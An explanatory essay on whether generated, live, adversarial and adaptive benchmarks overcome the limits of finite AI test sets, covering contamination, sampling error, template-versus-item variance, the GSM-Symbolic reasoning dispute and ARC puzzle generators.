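# Do Generated and Adaptive Benchmarks Solve the Problem of Finite Test Sets?

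## The objection to finite test sets and four kinds of changing test

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks never change their questions, which has become a problem for two reasons. The large language models behind today's chatbots learn from text gathered across the internet, where test questions and their answers often end up. People also use these models for almost any kind of work, far more than a fixed list of questions can cover. Some benchmarks therefore change their questions. A program writes new ones for every test, the organisers replace old questions with recent material, people write questions intended to make a particular model fail, or an algorithm picks questions to suit the model it is testing.

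### What a score estimates

An item is one test question or task and the rule for scoring it. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, each item is a school-level word problem, and a model earns credit only if its final answer exactly matches the stored one. The model's score is the share of items it gets right.

Hardly anyone wants to know about those particular word problems. A score is useful as an estimate of how often the model would succeed on some larger body of tasks, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics of that step. Suppose the n items came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions, and let μ be the model's average success over that whole population. The observed score p is then an estimate of μ, and its standard error (the typical size of the miss) is

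√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a model that gets half its items right, this comes to about 9 percentage points with 30 items and under 1 point with 3,000. The formula doesn't include the size of the super-population, which is why a pollster can learn about a country of three hundred million people from a sample of a thousand. So a test set's finite size is not in itself an objection to it.

The formula assumes that items are drawn at random from the population, but they seldom are. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1 percent used random sampling at least in part, while 12.3 percent took all their items from datasets that were easy to get. For most abilities, such as reasoning, there is also no list of all possible problems to sample from.

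*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is success on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is success across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs wider error bars. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only questions similar to those on the test, so its error bar doesn't account for kinds of tasks the test never contained.

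### The openness objection

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street picture book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. The Muppet Grover walks through rooms of particular things, such as the Carrot Room, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks presented as measuring "language understanding" or "visual understanding" in general fail in the same way, because they are "inherently specific, finite and contextual".

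Much of their evidence concerns how the tasks and data in benchmarks were chosen. The creators of GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English-language tasks, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals and cut them to eight or nine, partly because of licensing and file format. One of the creators of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, called it an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but in the 2011 version 45 percent of the images came from the United States, about 1 percent from China and 1.2 percent from India.

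Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, a term from psychological testing for whether a test measures what its users claim it measures. GLUE may be an excellent test of the tasks it contains but still provide weak evidence that a model understands language. Broader claims require more evidence. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for well-defined tasks, such as transcribing speech, but they reject enlarging general benchmarks as a solution, because a larger set of tasks still could not cover everything.

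The openness objection is the general form of this argument. It holds that no finite test set can measure general ability, because the tasks a general system may face are unbounded. Raji and colleagues set artificial general intelligence aside and wrote about vision and language, but their reasoning also applies to a system that is supposed to do anything. The comparison with polling doesn't answer the objection, because a pollster works from some list of the population and there is no catalogue of everything in the world.

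The objection overlooks that a test can predict performance on tasks it does not represent. In people, a vocabulary test predicts results on quite different mental tests fairly well, because human abilities tend to rise and fall together. If a model's abilities were similarly correlated, we could learn a good deal about its performance on a wide range of work from a narrow test. Whether they are is an empirical question, and Bean and colleagues give one reason for doubt. The AIME, an American school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore poor evidence of how well a model handles sums with large numbers, on which language models have done worse.

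### Leaks, small samples and missing kinds of task

Critics of fixed test sets can be objecting to quite different faults. The most familiar is leakage, or contamination, in which test items or their answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents a bad case. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems from twelve open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. Each could reproduce the original human-written fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

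Reusing test items can also inflate scores, even if the items never leak. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, each with a true success rate of one half, tests them all on the same 30 items and keeps the best. If the versions' results are independent, the winner will score about 67 percent on average, because the developer has picked the version that happened to suit those items. On 30 new items, it would score about 50 percent on average.

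Fresh items therefore fix both leakage and this kind of overfitting, but they don't widen the range of what is tested. If OpenAI replaced all 500 problems with new ones from the same twelve projects, the test would still consist entirely of repairs to Python code.

Fresh items also don't make a score precise. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one answer changes a model's score by more than 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that rerunning the same model with only the random seed changed gave scores with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that LiveBench, which keeps replacing its questions, averaged 55 examples per task. By the formula above, a model at 50 percent on one such task has a standard error of nearly 7 points. The paper also shows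 that this formula understates the uncertainty on small tests. In its simulations with 100 items, 95 percent error bars contained the true value 92.5 percent of the time, and the formula gives a model with a perfect score an error bar of zero.

More items would fix that but could still leave out whole kinds of task. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks, which contain 72,342 tasks, into the US government's occupational categories. A language model classified a sample of the tasks, and human annotators agreed with it about 90 percent of the time. Programming dominates. Management accounts for 1.4 percent of the examples and legal work for 0.3 percent, although most work in both fields happens on a computer.

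The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to the range of work it tests. WebShop, a simulated online store, has 12,251 tasks but touches only 8.7 percent of the work domains, while GDPval, which draws on professional jobs, touches 47.8 percent with 220 tasks. A score on all of WebShop would have a standard error of at most half a point, but it would only measure performance on shopping tasks. The nine tasks that Wang and colleagues took from the Remote Labor Index touch 21.7 percent of the domains, but nine tasks are too few for a percentage score to deserve much weight.

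This last fault concerns coverage, which is how well the items a test can produce represent the tasks its score is taken to measure. Wang and colleagues measure coverage generously, counting a domain as covered if it has even one task. The openness objection is also about coverage, because a benchmark with no leaks and scores precise to a tenth of a point could still omit tasks that its score is taken to measure.

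### Four designs that change their items

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, describe a changing benchmark as a starting dataset, possibly empty, plus a transformation that produces a new test set each time. This description is useful for examining any of these designs because it draws attention to what the transformation leaves unchanged.

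Programmatic generators are the easiest to write down exactly. An item generator is a program that turns some parameters and a random seed (an arbitrary number that fixes all the program's random choices) into a new item whose answer the program knows or can check. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, a set of 44 generated reasoning tasks, give the standard picture. For each task the generator is a function

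G : Θ × R → P,

where Θ is the set of allowed parameters, R the set of seeds and P the set of problems. Alongside it sits a verifier,

V : S × P → {0, 1},

which takes a proposed solution from the set S and a problem, and returns 1 if the solution is correct. For a sorting problem the verifier simply does the sorting. For a Sudoku, BeyondBench runs a solver to confirm that the grid has only one solution, and where a puzzle has several it accepts any of them.

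A template, a question pattern with slots for the details, makes about the smallest generator there is:

```python
import random

def make_item(largest, seed):
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    a = rng.randint(0, largest)
    b = rng.randint(0, largest)
    return f"What is {a} + {b}?", a + b
```

The parameter, `largest`, is the largest number allowed, and the verifier compares the model's answer with a + b. When `largest` is 9,999, a and b can each take 10,000 values, so these few lines can produce 100 million different questions.

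The support of a generator is the set of all items it can produce, here those 100 million sums. The distribution is how likely each of them is to come up. If D(x) is the probability of item x and s(x) the model's chance of getting x right, then a score on freshly generated items estimates

μ = Σ D(x) · s(x),

with the sum running over the support. For once the super-population is real: the program defines it, and every test is a genuine random draw from it. Anyone who wants a smaller standard error can run the program for longer.

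The distribution matters as much as the support. Suppose a model adds perfectly unless both numbers have four digits, in which case it is right half the time. In the program above, 81 percent of the items have two four-digit numbers, so the model would score about 60 percent. The program could instead pick a length from one to four digits for each number, with equal chances, and then a number of that length. The support would be the same 100 million sums, but only one item in sixteen would have two four-digit numbers, and the same model would score about 97 percent.

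Srivastava and colleagues rest their formal defence against contamination on each task having more than 10¹⁵ combinations of parameters and seeds, but different seeds can give the same question. The addition program accepts 64-bit seeds, of which there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but it can produce only 100 million different questions. Some BeyondBench tasks do have more than 10¹⁵ different questions, since there are far more than that many lists of eight numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only exact repeats. In their view, a model that picks up a general method from similar problems has learned what the test is meant to measure.

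A generated test, then, draws new items from a fixed program. In the addition example, D(x) is zero for every subtraction, so no number of fresh draws will include one. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) uses a more inventive program that changes the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making the plus sign mean multiplication or adding 5 to every result. The seed selects the expression and details such as the constant to add, but the nine kinds of rule change and the source of the expressions, GSM8K, stay the same from test to test.

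A live benchmark regularly replaces its items with material that appeared after the models were trained. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as the past year's mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming-contest sites. Because the new material comes from the outside world, it can contain things that no programmer thought of in advance. The organisers keep the sources, task categories and scoring method fixed or change them slowly, so a benchmark that draws on programming contests will have new contest problems next month but no legal work.

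In adversarial collection, people try to write questions that a given model gets wrong. They keep a question if the model fails it, usually after someone else has confirmed that it has a clear right answer. Dynabench, a platform that Kiela and colleagues described in 2021, works this way. The questions vary with the writers' ingenuity, and the target model changes when the organisers bring in a newer one. The instructions, question format and pool of writers stay the same. Nobody can list the support of such a test, because it includes anything those writers might think of. Its distribution is heavily weighted towards one model's weaknesses.

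Adaptive testing, long used in computerised school and admissions exams, chooses each question from a bank based on the answers so far. A right answer leads to a harder question and a wrong answer to an easier one, so few questions are far too easy or far too hard for the model being tested. Two models can get almost entirely different questions, and a statistical model of question difficulty puts their results on one scale. The bank, the difficulty estimates and the selection rule are all fixed. Adaptive selection mainly improves the precision gained from each question, and it can't test anything the bank leaves out. Some newer systems have no bank. In TreeEval, which Chen and colleagues include in their survey, a language model writes each follow-up question in response to the previous answer, and the fixed part is the model that writes the questions.

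Designers of changing tests disagree about how much changing the items achieves. *EnigmaForge: The Question Is Hidden in the Story* (2026) presents a generator of story puzzles and says that nothing needs to stay secret "because nothing is fixed". *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cautions that changing the items does not by itself guarantee systematic coverage of what models can do. The question is whether the full sceptical position, the relocation claim, is right that changing the items only moves the finite-set problem into the fixed design that produces them.

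## Many fresh items from a limited number of templates

Item generators are a good place to start testing the relocation claim, because we can use statistics to calculate exactly how much a fresh draw of items can establish. The number of templates behind a generator usually matters far more than the number of items it produces.

### What fresh draws secure

New seeds make memorised answers nearly worthless. The addition program described earlier can produce 100 million different sums. Suppose a million of them have leaked into a model's training data and the model remembers every one. Only about 1 percent of the items in a fresh test will be among them, so the leak can raise the score by at most about 1 point. Many generators have a far larger support, which makes the effect smaller still. (A model may also learn the template itself from leaked items, which is the subject of the next section.)

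Fresh draws also prevent the overfitting that comes from reusing one test set. Developers often look at a model's scores, change the model in response and test it again on the same items. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and it is riskier than keeping the best of twenty versions.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how badly this can go wrong by simulating data with nothing to learn. Each of 20,000 records has 10,000 random numbers and a label that amounts to a coin flip, so no method can predict the labels of new records more than half the time. An analyst puts half the records in a training set and half in a "holdout" set for testing. The analyst then builds a classifier that takes a vote among 500 columns of numbers that correlate with the label in the same direction, and by at least a minimum amount, in both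 sets. The classifier scores over 63 percent on the holdout set.

A short calculation reproduces this figure. The minimum is one standard deviation of what chance produces, and about 5 percent of meaningless columns will clear it in the same direction in both sets. That makes about 500 columns. Each has a correlation of only about 0.015 with the holdout labels, but a vote among 500 columns that all lean slightly the right way is correct with probability

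Φ(0.015 × √500) ≈ 0.63,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new records the columns lean neither way, and accuracy falls back to 50 percent. The analyst used the holdout set only to check which columns looked promising, and that was enough to ruin it as a test.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on competition leaderboards that works in much the same way. A contestant who knows nothing about the problem submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps those that scored at least 50 percent, and submits the majority answer to each question among them. The leaderboard score climbs as the number of random submissions grows, but the final submission still gets only about half right on test questions that the leaderboard doesn't use.

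In practice the damage can be small. Blum and Hardt also examined 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests, and found little overfitting. The gaps between the public scores and the scores on hidden data were about what chance would produce. They suggest this may be because contestants learn very little about the hidden answers if they only use the leaderboard to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best. Their proposed leaderboard, the Ladder, restricts contestants to this use by announcing a new score only if it beats their previous best by a certain margin. For language-model benchmarks, leaked answers are probably a bigger problem than adaptive reuse.

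Someone with a generator can do without such rules, because every version of a model can have its own new items. Suppose a test consists of N independent items from the generator, p is the model's score and μ is its average success over everything the generator produces. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, then gives

Pr(|p − μ| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²).

With 20,000 items, the chance that the score misses μ by more than 1 point is below 4 percent. To cover several versions of a model, we multiply the right-hand side by the number of versions. If a developer tests twenty versions on 40,000 items each, the chance that any of the twenty scores is off by more than 1 point is below 1.4 percent.

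This calculation is valid on a reused test set only if the developer settled on all twenty versions before seeing any scores, as Blum and Hardt point out. If each version is tested on new items, the calculation is valid however the developer arrived at the versions, because nobody can fit a model to items that don't exist yet. It also requires no assumptions about how the model works or what the items are like.

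### What the guarantee leaves out

The μ in Hoeffding's inequality covers only the generator's own items, and most people who read a score care about something wider.

Suppose the generator's items fairly represent 30 percent of the work that a score is supposed to measure. If the model's success rate on the remaining 70 percent is r, its success rate on the whole is

0.3 × μ + 0.7 × r.

For a model with μ = 0.9, this could be anything from 27 percent (if r is 0) to 97 percent (if r is 1). The formula doesn't include the number of items, so another billion items would let us estimate μ to several decimal places but wouldn't narrow the range. Narrowing it requires better coverage. If the generator represented 90 percent of the work, the range would run from 81 to 91 percent.

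That is the worst case, because it assumes we know nothing about the rest of the work. We can do better if the templates are a random sample from a larger collection of possible templates. Sampling theory then also applies to the templates, and we can use the generator's results to infer something about templates that nobody has written.

GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates based on the word problems in GSM8K, comes close to this favourable case. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, picked 100 questions at random from GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute call from a phone booth that charges $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. If a and b are the two prices, t is the minute at which the price changes and L is the length of the call, the answer is

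a·t + b·(L − t),

which here comes to $31. The templates include conditions on the values, for instance that a division has to give a whole number. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 items from each template, which made 5,000 in all.

All the items from the phone-booth template need the same reasoning, so a model will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, depending on whether it understands two-stage prices. We therefore learn less about a model from fifty such items than from fifty unrelated questions.

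### Why another template is worth more than another item

How much less depends on two quantities. Let q be the share of a template's possible items that the model gets right, which will be near 1 for some templates and much lower for others. Let σ² be the variance of q across the larger collection from which the templates come.

Now pick one template at random, generate n items from it and record the share that the model gets right. This share varies because of which template we happened to pick, and also because of which items the template happened to produce. The two sources of variance add up:

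variance for one template = σ² + E[q(1 − q)]/n.

Here q(1 − q) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer when the success rate is q, and E stands for the average across templates. A benchmark score is the mean over k templates, so its variance is this quantity divided by k:

Var(p) = σ²/k + E[q(1 − q)]/(kn).

The between-template part, σ²/k, shrinks only when we add templates, while the within-template part shrinks when we add either templates or items. If n is 1, the two parts add up to μ(1 − μ)/k, which is the ordinary formula for k unrelated questions.

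Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) provide figures for this formula in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They corrected the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates, native speakers translated them into 14 other languages, and a program generated 20 items from each template in each language, or 2,000 items per language. Their printed formula is for the mean of a single template, so it must be divided by k to apply to a whole score.

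A model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.29 points. With 20 items per template, differences between templates account for 93 percent of the variance. Adding more items per template could reduce the standard error by at most 3.4 percent, to about 2.21 points. Halving it would take about 400 templates.

We can work backwards from these results to the two unknowns. The success rate q has a standard deviation of about 22 points across templates, and E[q(1 − q)] is about 0.073. With those values, the formula gives the standard error for other designs:

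| Templates | Items from each | Total items | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 1.1 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.2 |

Four of these designs use 2,000 items and cost the same to run, yet their largest standard error is six times their smallest. Designers still tend to use few templates and many items because a program can generate items for almost nothing, while a person has to write and check every template. BeyondBench, for example, has only 44 tasks.

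The table also shows that treating all 2,000 items as unrelated questions gives a standard error of about 0.8 points, when the correct figure is nearly three times as large. A 3-point difference between two models' scores could then look clear when it might come from the choice of templates.

Generated items still improve on the original questions. A score on the 100 original questions has a standard error of 3.35 points, and using 20 versions of each question reduces that error by a factor of 1.46. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculate that it would take about 213 original questions to match this. By the same calculation, these 100 templates can't give more precision than about 230 original questions, however many items the program generates.

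A few templates may be enough to rank models. Enevoldsen and colleagues found that 10 templates put their models in nearly the same order as all 100 did, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The correlation rose to 0.99 with 50 templates. All the models are tested on the same templates, so an unusually hard selection lowers every model's score. The models also differed greatly in size, which makes them easy to rank. Ranking two models of similar ability would take far more templates.

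Enevoldsen and colleagues note, however, that their generator changes names, numbers and other surface details but keeps the structure of each problem. If it also changed the structure, more of the variance would lie within templates and extra items would be more useful.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had already tried structural changes in separate sets of templates. In the phone-booth problem, they added a third price that applies after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills over $10. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, got 82.1 percent of the ordinary generated items right, but only 64.8 percent with one extra clause and 44.8 percent with two. If one template could produce all three forms of the problem, its items would differ much more from each other, σ² would be smaller, and we would learn more from generating more items, though someone would still have to decide which clauses the program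 may add.

### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists ran into the same problem, which Herbert Clark called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs, and shows 20 nouns and 20 verbs to a group of volunteers. The usual analysis treated the volunteers as a sample of people in general, but it treated the words as though no other nouns and verbs existed. If a few of the nouns were especially familiar, the volunteers would recognise the nouns faster on average for that reason alone. Testing a thousand more volunteers on the same words would make the result look more certain without removing the error.

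The remedy is to treat the words as a sample too. Researchers now commonly do this with mixed-effects models, which estimate how much results vary both between people and between words. In a generated benchmark, templates correspond to the words and seeds to the volunteers. Like volunteers, seeds are easy to add, but adding them doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only a hundred templates.

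In 1968 Wells Hively and colleagues, and separately H. G. Osburn, described templates for school tests that they called item forms. An item form has slots and a list of what may go in each. One form might cover every subtraction problem that takes a two-digit number from a three-digit number and requires borrowing. The purpose was to define the exact set of questions that a test score referred to. A test could then be a random sample from that set, and a pupil's score would estimate the share of those questions the pupil could answer correctly.

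This is the same idea as an item generator, and it has the same limit. Whether the universe of items covers "arithmetic", or anything else a teacher cares about, depends on who wrote the forms and what they included.

Lee Cronbach and colleagues built generalizability theory around this point in the 1960s and early 1970s. The theory splits the variation in test scores by source, such as the questions, the examiners and the day of the test. Analysts estimate how much each source contributes and use the results to decide how many questions or examiners a test needs. The table above shows a calculation of this kind, with templates and items as the sources.

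In generalizability theory, analysts must also say what they want to generalise to, because a score's margin of error depends on it. If we only care about these 100 templates, differences between templates don't add to the error. The standard error of a score in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* is then about 0.6 points, and more items would bring it as close to zero as we like. If we care about school word problems of the same general kind, the standard error is 2.29 points, and more items from the same templates barely reduce it.

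NIST draws a similar distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. We can't calculate a standard error for mathematics as a whole from these data, because the templates aren't a random sample of it.

### A disputed result from GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic became well known for the conclusions Mirzadeh and colleagues drew from it. They tested 25 models from 2024 or earlier, and 21 scored higher on the 100 original items than the centre of their scores on the generated sets. Leaked questions were one possible explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues also offered a broader hypothesis, that language models of the time imitated reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

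They divided their 5,000 items into 50 sets of 100, each with one item from every template. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. This gap is unsurprising, because its scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points, and we should expect the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a normal distribution with that standard deviation to be about 13 points apart.

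The more serious problem is how to test whether a drop is real. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the 50 generated scores with the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. Phi-3.5-mini, for instance, got 88.0 percent on the originals and averaged 82.1 percent on the generated sets, with a standard deviation of 3.38 points between sets. The standard error of that average is 3.38/√50, or about 0.5 points, so the 5.9-point drop looks like 12 standard errors.

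But the originals are also one set of 100 questions, with one question from each template. If they weren't special, their score would vary as much as the score on any other set. Compared with that variation, the drop is only about 1.7 standard deviations, which isn't significant at the usual 5 percent level. Treating the score on a particular set of questions as though it had no sampling error is a mistake closely related to Clark's fallacy.

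Mirzadeh and colleagues responded to this kind of criticism in a later version of the paper. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of their critics, Ivanova and colleagues, but reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who truly understands a problem should solve every version of it, so a model that solves some versions and fails others has already shown a weakness.

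The figures in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* imply that about 60 percent of the variance in a single answer lies within templates, so models often solve one version of a problem and fail another. A fixed test with one version of each problem can't reveal this. But this variation doesn't show that the original questions were easier because the models had memorised them, which is what the drop in scores was supposed to suggest.

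Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the comparison on 20 of the 25 models with the method that grew out of Clark's criticism, a mixed-effects model that allows each template its own difficulty. They estimated uncertainty by resampling whole templates instead of single items. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. After they corrected for having run 20 tests, only Microsoft's phi-2 still did, falling from 60.0 to 39.7 percent.

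The rerun also casts doubt on the largest drop in the original results. Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that Google's Gemma-7b fell from 50.0 to 25.6 percent, but Długosz and colleagues measured 47.7 percent, only 0.3 points below their own score for the model on the original questions. The 25.6 percent was probably a copying error, since Mirzadeh and colleagues' table has the same figure for the instruction-tuned version of the model.

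The results are compatible with a modest drop in nearly all 20 models, not just the 8 with a significant one. In the rerun, 19 models did worse on the generated items, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. The standard error of each drop was roughly 3 points. If every model had a true drop of 5 points, a test this imprecise would find a significant change in only about 7 or 8 of them. However, the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because all the models took the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be a little easier than the generated ones, almost every score would fall.

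### Choices that the author didn't notice

Długosz and colleagues found that the original questions were probably a little easier, because they contained smaller numbers. They compared all the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets of questions using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12, meaning that for some value, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the generated questions than in the originals.

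Mirzadeh and colleagues had explained in an appendix why the generated items included larger numbers. They tried to keep each number close to its original range. But many combinations of values broke a template's conditions, for instance by producing a fraction of a person, so they widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid items.

They decided that this didn't matter, because the answers were mostly still short and two models, Gemma2-9B and Phi3-Medium, were nearly perfect at adding numbers of that length. However, some of the models with significant drops were much weaker than these two. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had it write a short Python program for each problem and let the computer do the arithmetic. It then scored 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the generated items.

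Długosz and colleagues then added the size of the numbers to their statistical model, measured as the sum of the logarithms of the numbers in each question. With this control, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

But larger numbers don't necessarily explain the drop in all four. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds of a right answer on a generated item were 0.33 times the odds on an original before the adjustment and 0.59 times afterwards, so the size of the numbers may account for much of the difference. For Google's gemma-2b, the ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the drop lost significance mainly because it was already close to the threshold. The measure is also crude, because it ignores fractions and the kind of arithmetic a problem requires. Phi-2's drop stayed significant after the adjustment, even though it disappeared when a computer did the arithmetic.

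*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* provides another reason to doubt that memorised questions explain most of the drop. Across 705 combinations of model and language, Enevoldsen and colleagues found that scores were 3.14 points lower on generated items than on the originals. If the models had memorised GSM8K, we would expect the largest drop in English, since the questions first appeared in English and have circulated most in it. English instead had the smallest drop, at 1.7 points (95 percent interval −0.6 to 4.0), and Russian had the largest, at 5.5 points. The estimates for single languages are too uncertain to be conclusive, and some GSM8K questions have been available in translation for years. Still, slightly harder generated items would explain this pattern better than memorisation would.

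The wider number ranges were a reasonable solution to a practical problem, and Mirzadeh and colleagues disclosed them. But the ranges still affected the results, and generating more items couldn't have exposed or corrected that effect. Fifty thousand items from the same templates would have measured the same drop more precisely and made it look even more convincing.

The main difference between a generator and a collection of separately written questions is that a mistake in a template spoils every item the template produces, while a mistake in a separately written question spoils only that question.

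When Enevoldsen and colleagues checked the templates, they found an ambiguous question about how much more likely a person is to roll a number greater than 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The answer could be 200 percent or 25 percentage points, depending on whether the reader takes it to mean a ratio or a difference. They found such faults by generating 20 items from each template and reviewing every template on which a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave a wrong answer. This is a good use for generated items, since a template that a strong model keeps failing is worth checking. But this method won't catch a template that is too easy, or one whose stored answer is wrong in the same way as the model's.

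Scoring rules can cause the same kind of trouble. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* requires models to put their final answer in a box, using a standard typesetting command, and counts an answer as wrong if the scoring program can't find it. Models followed this rule 94.5 percent of the time in German but 77.1 percent of the time in Marathi. Enevoldsen and colleagues argue that reporting the answer as asked is part of the task. But the rule could lower a model's Marathi score by many points even when its arithmetic is correct, and it applies to every item from every template.

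## Whether a model can learn the generator instead of the ability

Fresh items make memorised answers nearly useless, but a model can still learn how the generator works. The addition program described earlier uses one sentence pattern and one operation, so a few examples show what the rest look like. A developer who has the code can also produce as many practice items as they like.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued on these grounds against generating test items by program. The paper also introduced ARC (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), a set of 1,000 puzzles, most of them made by hand. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

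### Chollet's case against a "master" program

The argument has four steps:

1. One fixed "master" program produces all the items.
2. The program is probably simple, because the test's developer had to write it.
3. Working out the program is enough to solve every item.
4. A high score therefore need not show any broad ability.

Chollet also says that nobody should be able to get a good score simply by training on unlimited data, so a benchmark should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will. A public generator can't meet this requirement, because its purpose is to produce such examples.

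The claim that there is one program is true almost by definition, since we can combine any number of generators into a program that picks one at random. But that program may be large. Some recent collections contain hundreds of generators, and working out one may not help with another.

Individual generators tend to be simple. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) presents a generator for each of ARC's 400 training puzzles. The median generator has 40 lines of code, and each can produce at least 10,000 different examples of its puzzle.

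These generators also show that a short program can produce new examples of a handmade puzzle. ARC is protected because its scoring puzzles follow different rules from the training puzzles, and because 200 of the scoring puzzles are private. A model that had mastered all 400 of Hodel's generators would still have no program for the next private puzzle. Hodel considers solving different but related puzzles much more relevant than solving new examples of a familiar one.

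Working out a program from its output is also hard because many programs can agree on all the examples seen so far. In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) wrote a second set of generators for the same 400 puzzles. They stay close to the original puzzles in features such as grid size and the number of objects, while Hodel's vary these as widely as the rule reasonably allows. A third team had written solution programs for some of the puzzles, and Moffitt ran these on examples from both sets of generators. The programs solved every example from Moffitt's generators, but their success rate on Hodel's was 3.7 percent.

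### Programs that are easy to run and hard to reverse

The weakest step in Chollet's argument is the claim that working out the program is enough to solve the items. A generator makes some random choices, r, and computes from them a question q(r) and an answer a(r). Someone who knows the program can compute both from r, but the test-taker sees only q(r) and has to work out a(r) without knowing r.

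In the addition program, r is the pair of numbers shown in the question. The code then adds them, so it contains a complete method for solving every item.

The Tower of Hanoi is nearly as transparent. The puzzle starts with n disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The player must move them all to the third peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To solve it, the player moves the top n − 1 disks to the second peg, moves the largest disk to the third, and moves the other n − 1 on top of it. The same method works for the smaller stacks, and the full solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

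Now consider a generator that multiplies two prime numbers:

```python
def make_item(digits, rng):
    p = random_prime(digits, rng)
    q = random_prime(digits, rng)
    return f"Which two primes multiply to give {p * q}?", {p, q}
```

This program is about as short as the addition program, but the question hides r. A laptop can find two 300-digit primes and multiply them in seconds. No publicly known method lets ordinary computers recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time, and reading the code doesn't help. (Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible.)

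*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea in some of its 400 "verifiable environments", each of which pairs a generator with a program that checks answers. The Sudoku generator scrambles a completed grid and blanks some of the cells. Another environment asks for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. Its generator puts the points in a random order, adds the links that make this order a valid route, and hides the route among other random links. A third builds a random function, differentiates it and asks for a function with that derivative. It checks an answer by differentiating again, so it never has to integrate, which is harder.

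Moffitt similarly reports that for most ARC puzzles, writing the generator was easier than writing a solver, because the generator can draw the input and output grids together.

Knowing the code can still help, especially if the items are small. In the network environment, the easiest level has three points, so there are only six possible orders to try. Finding such routes is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every large network. But small networks are easy, and even large ones may be if a program generates them at random.

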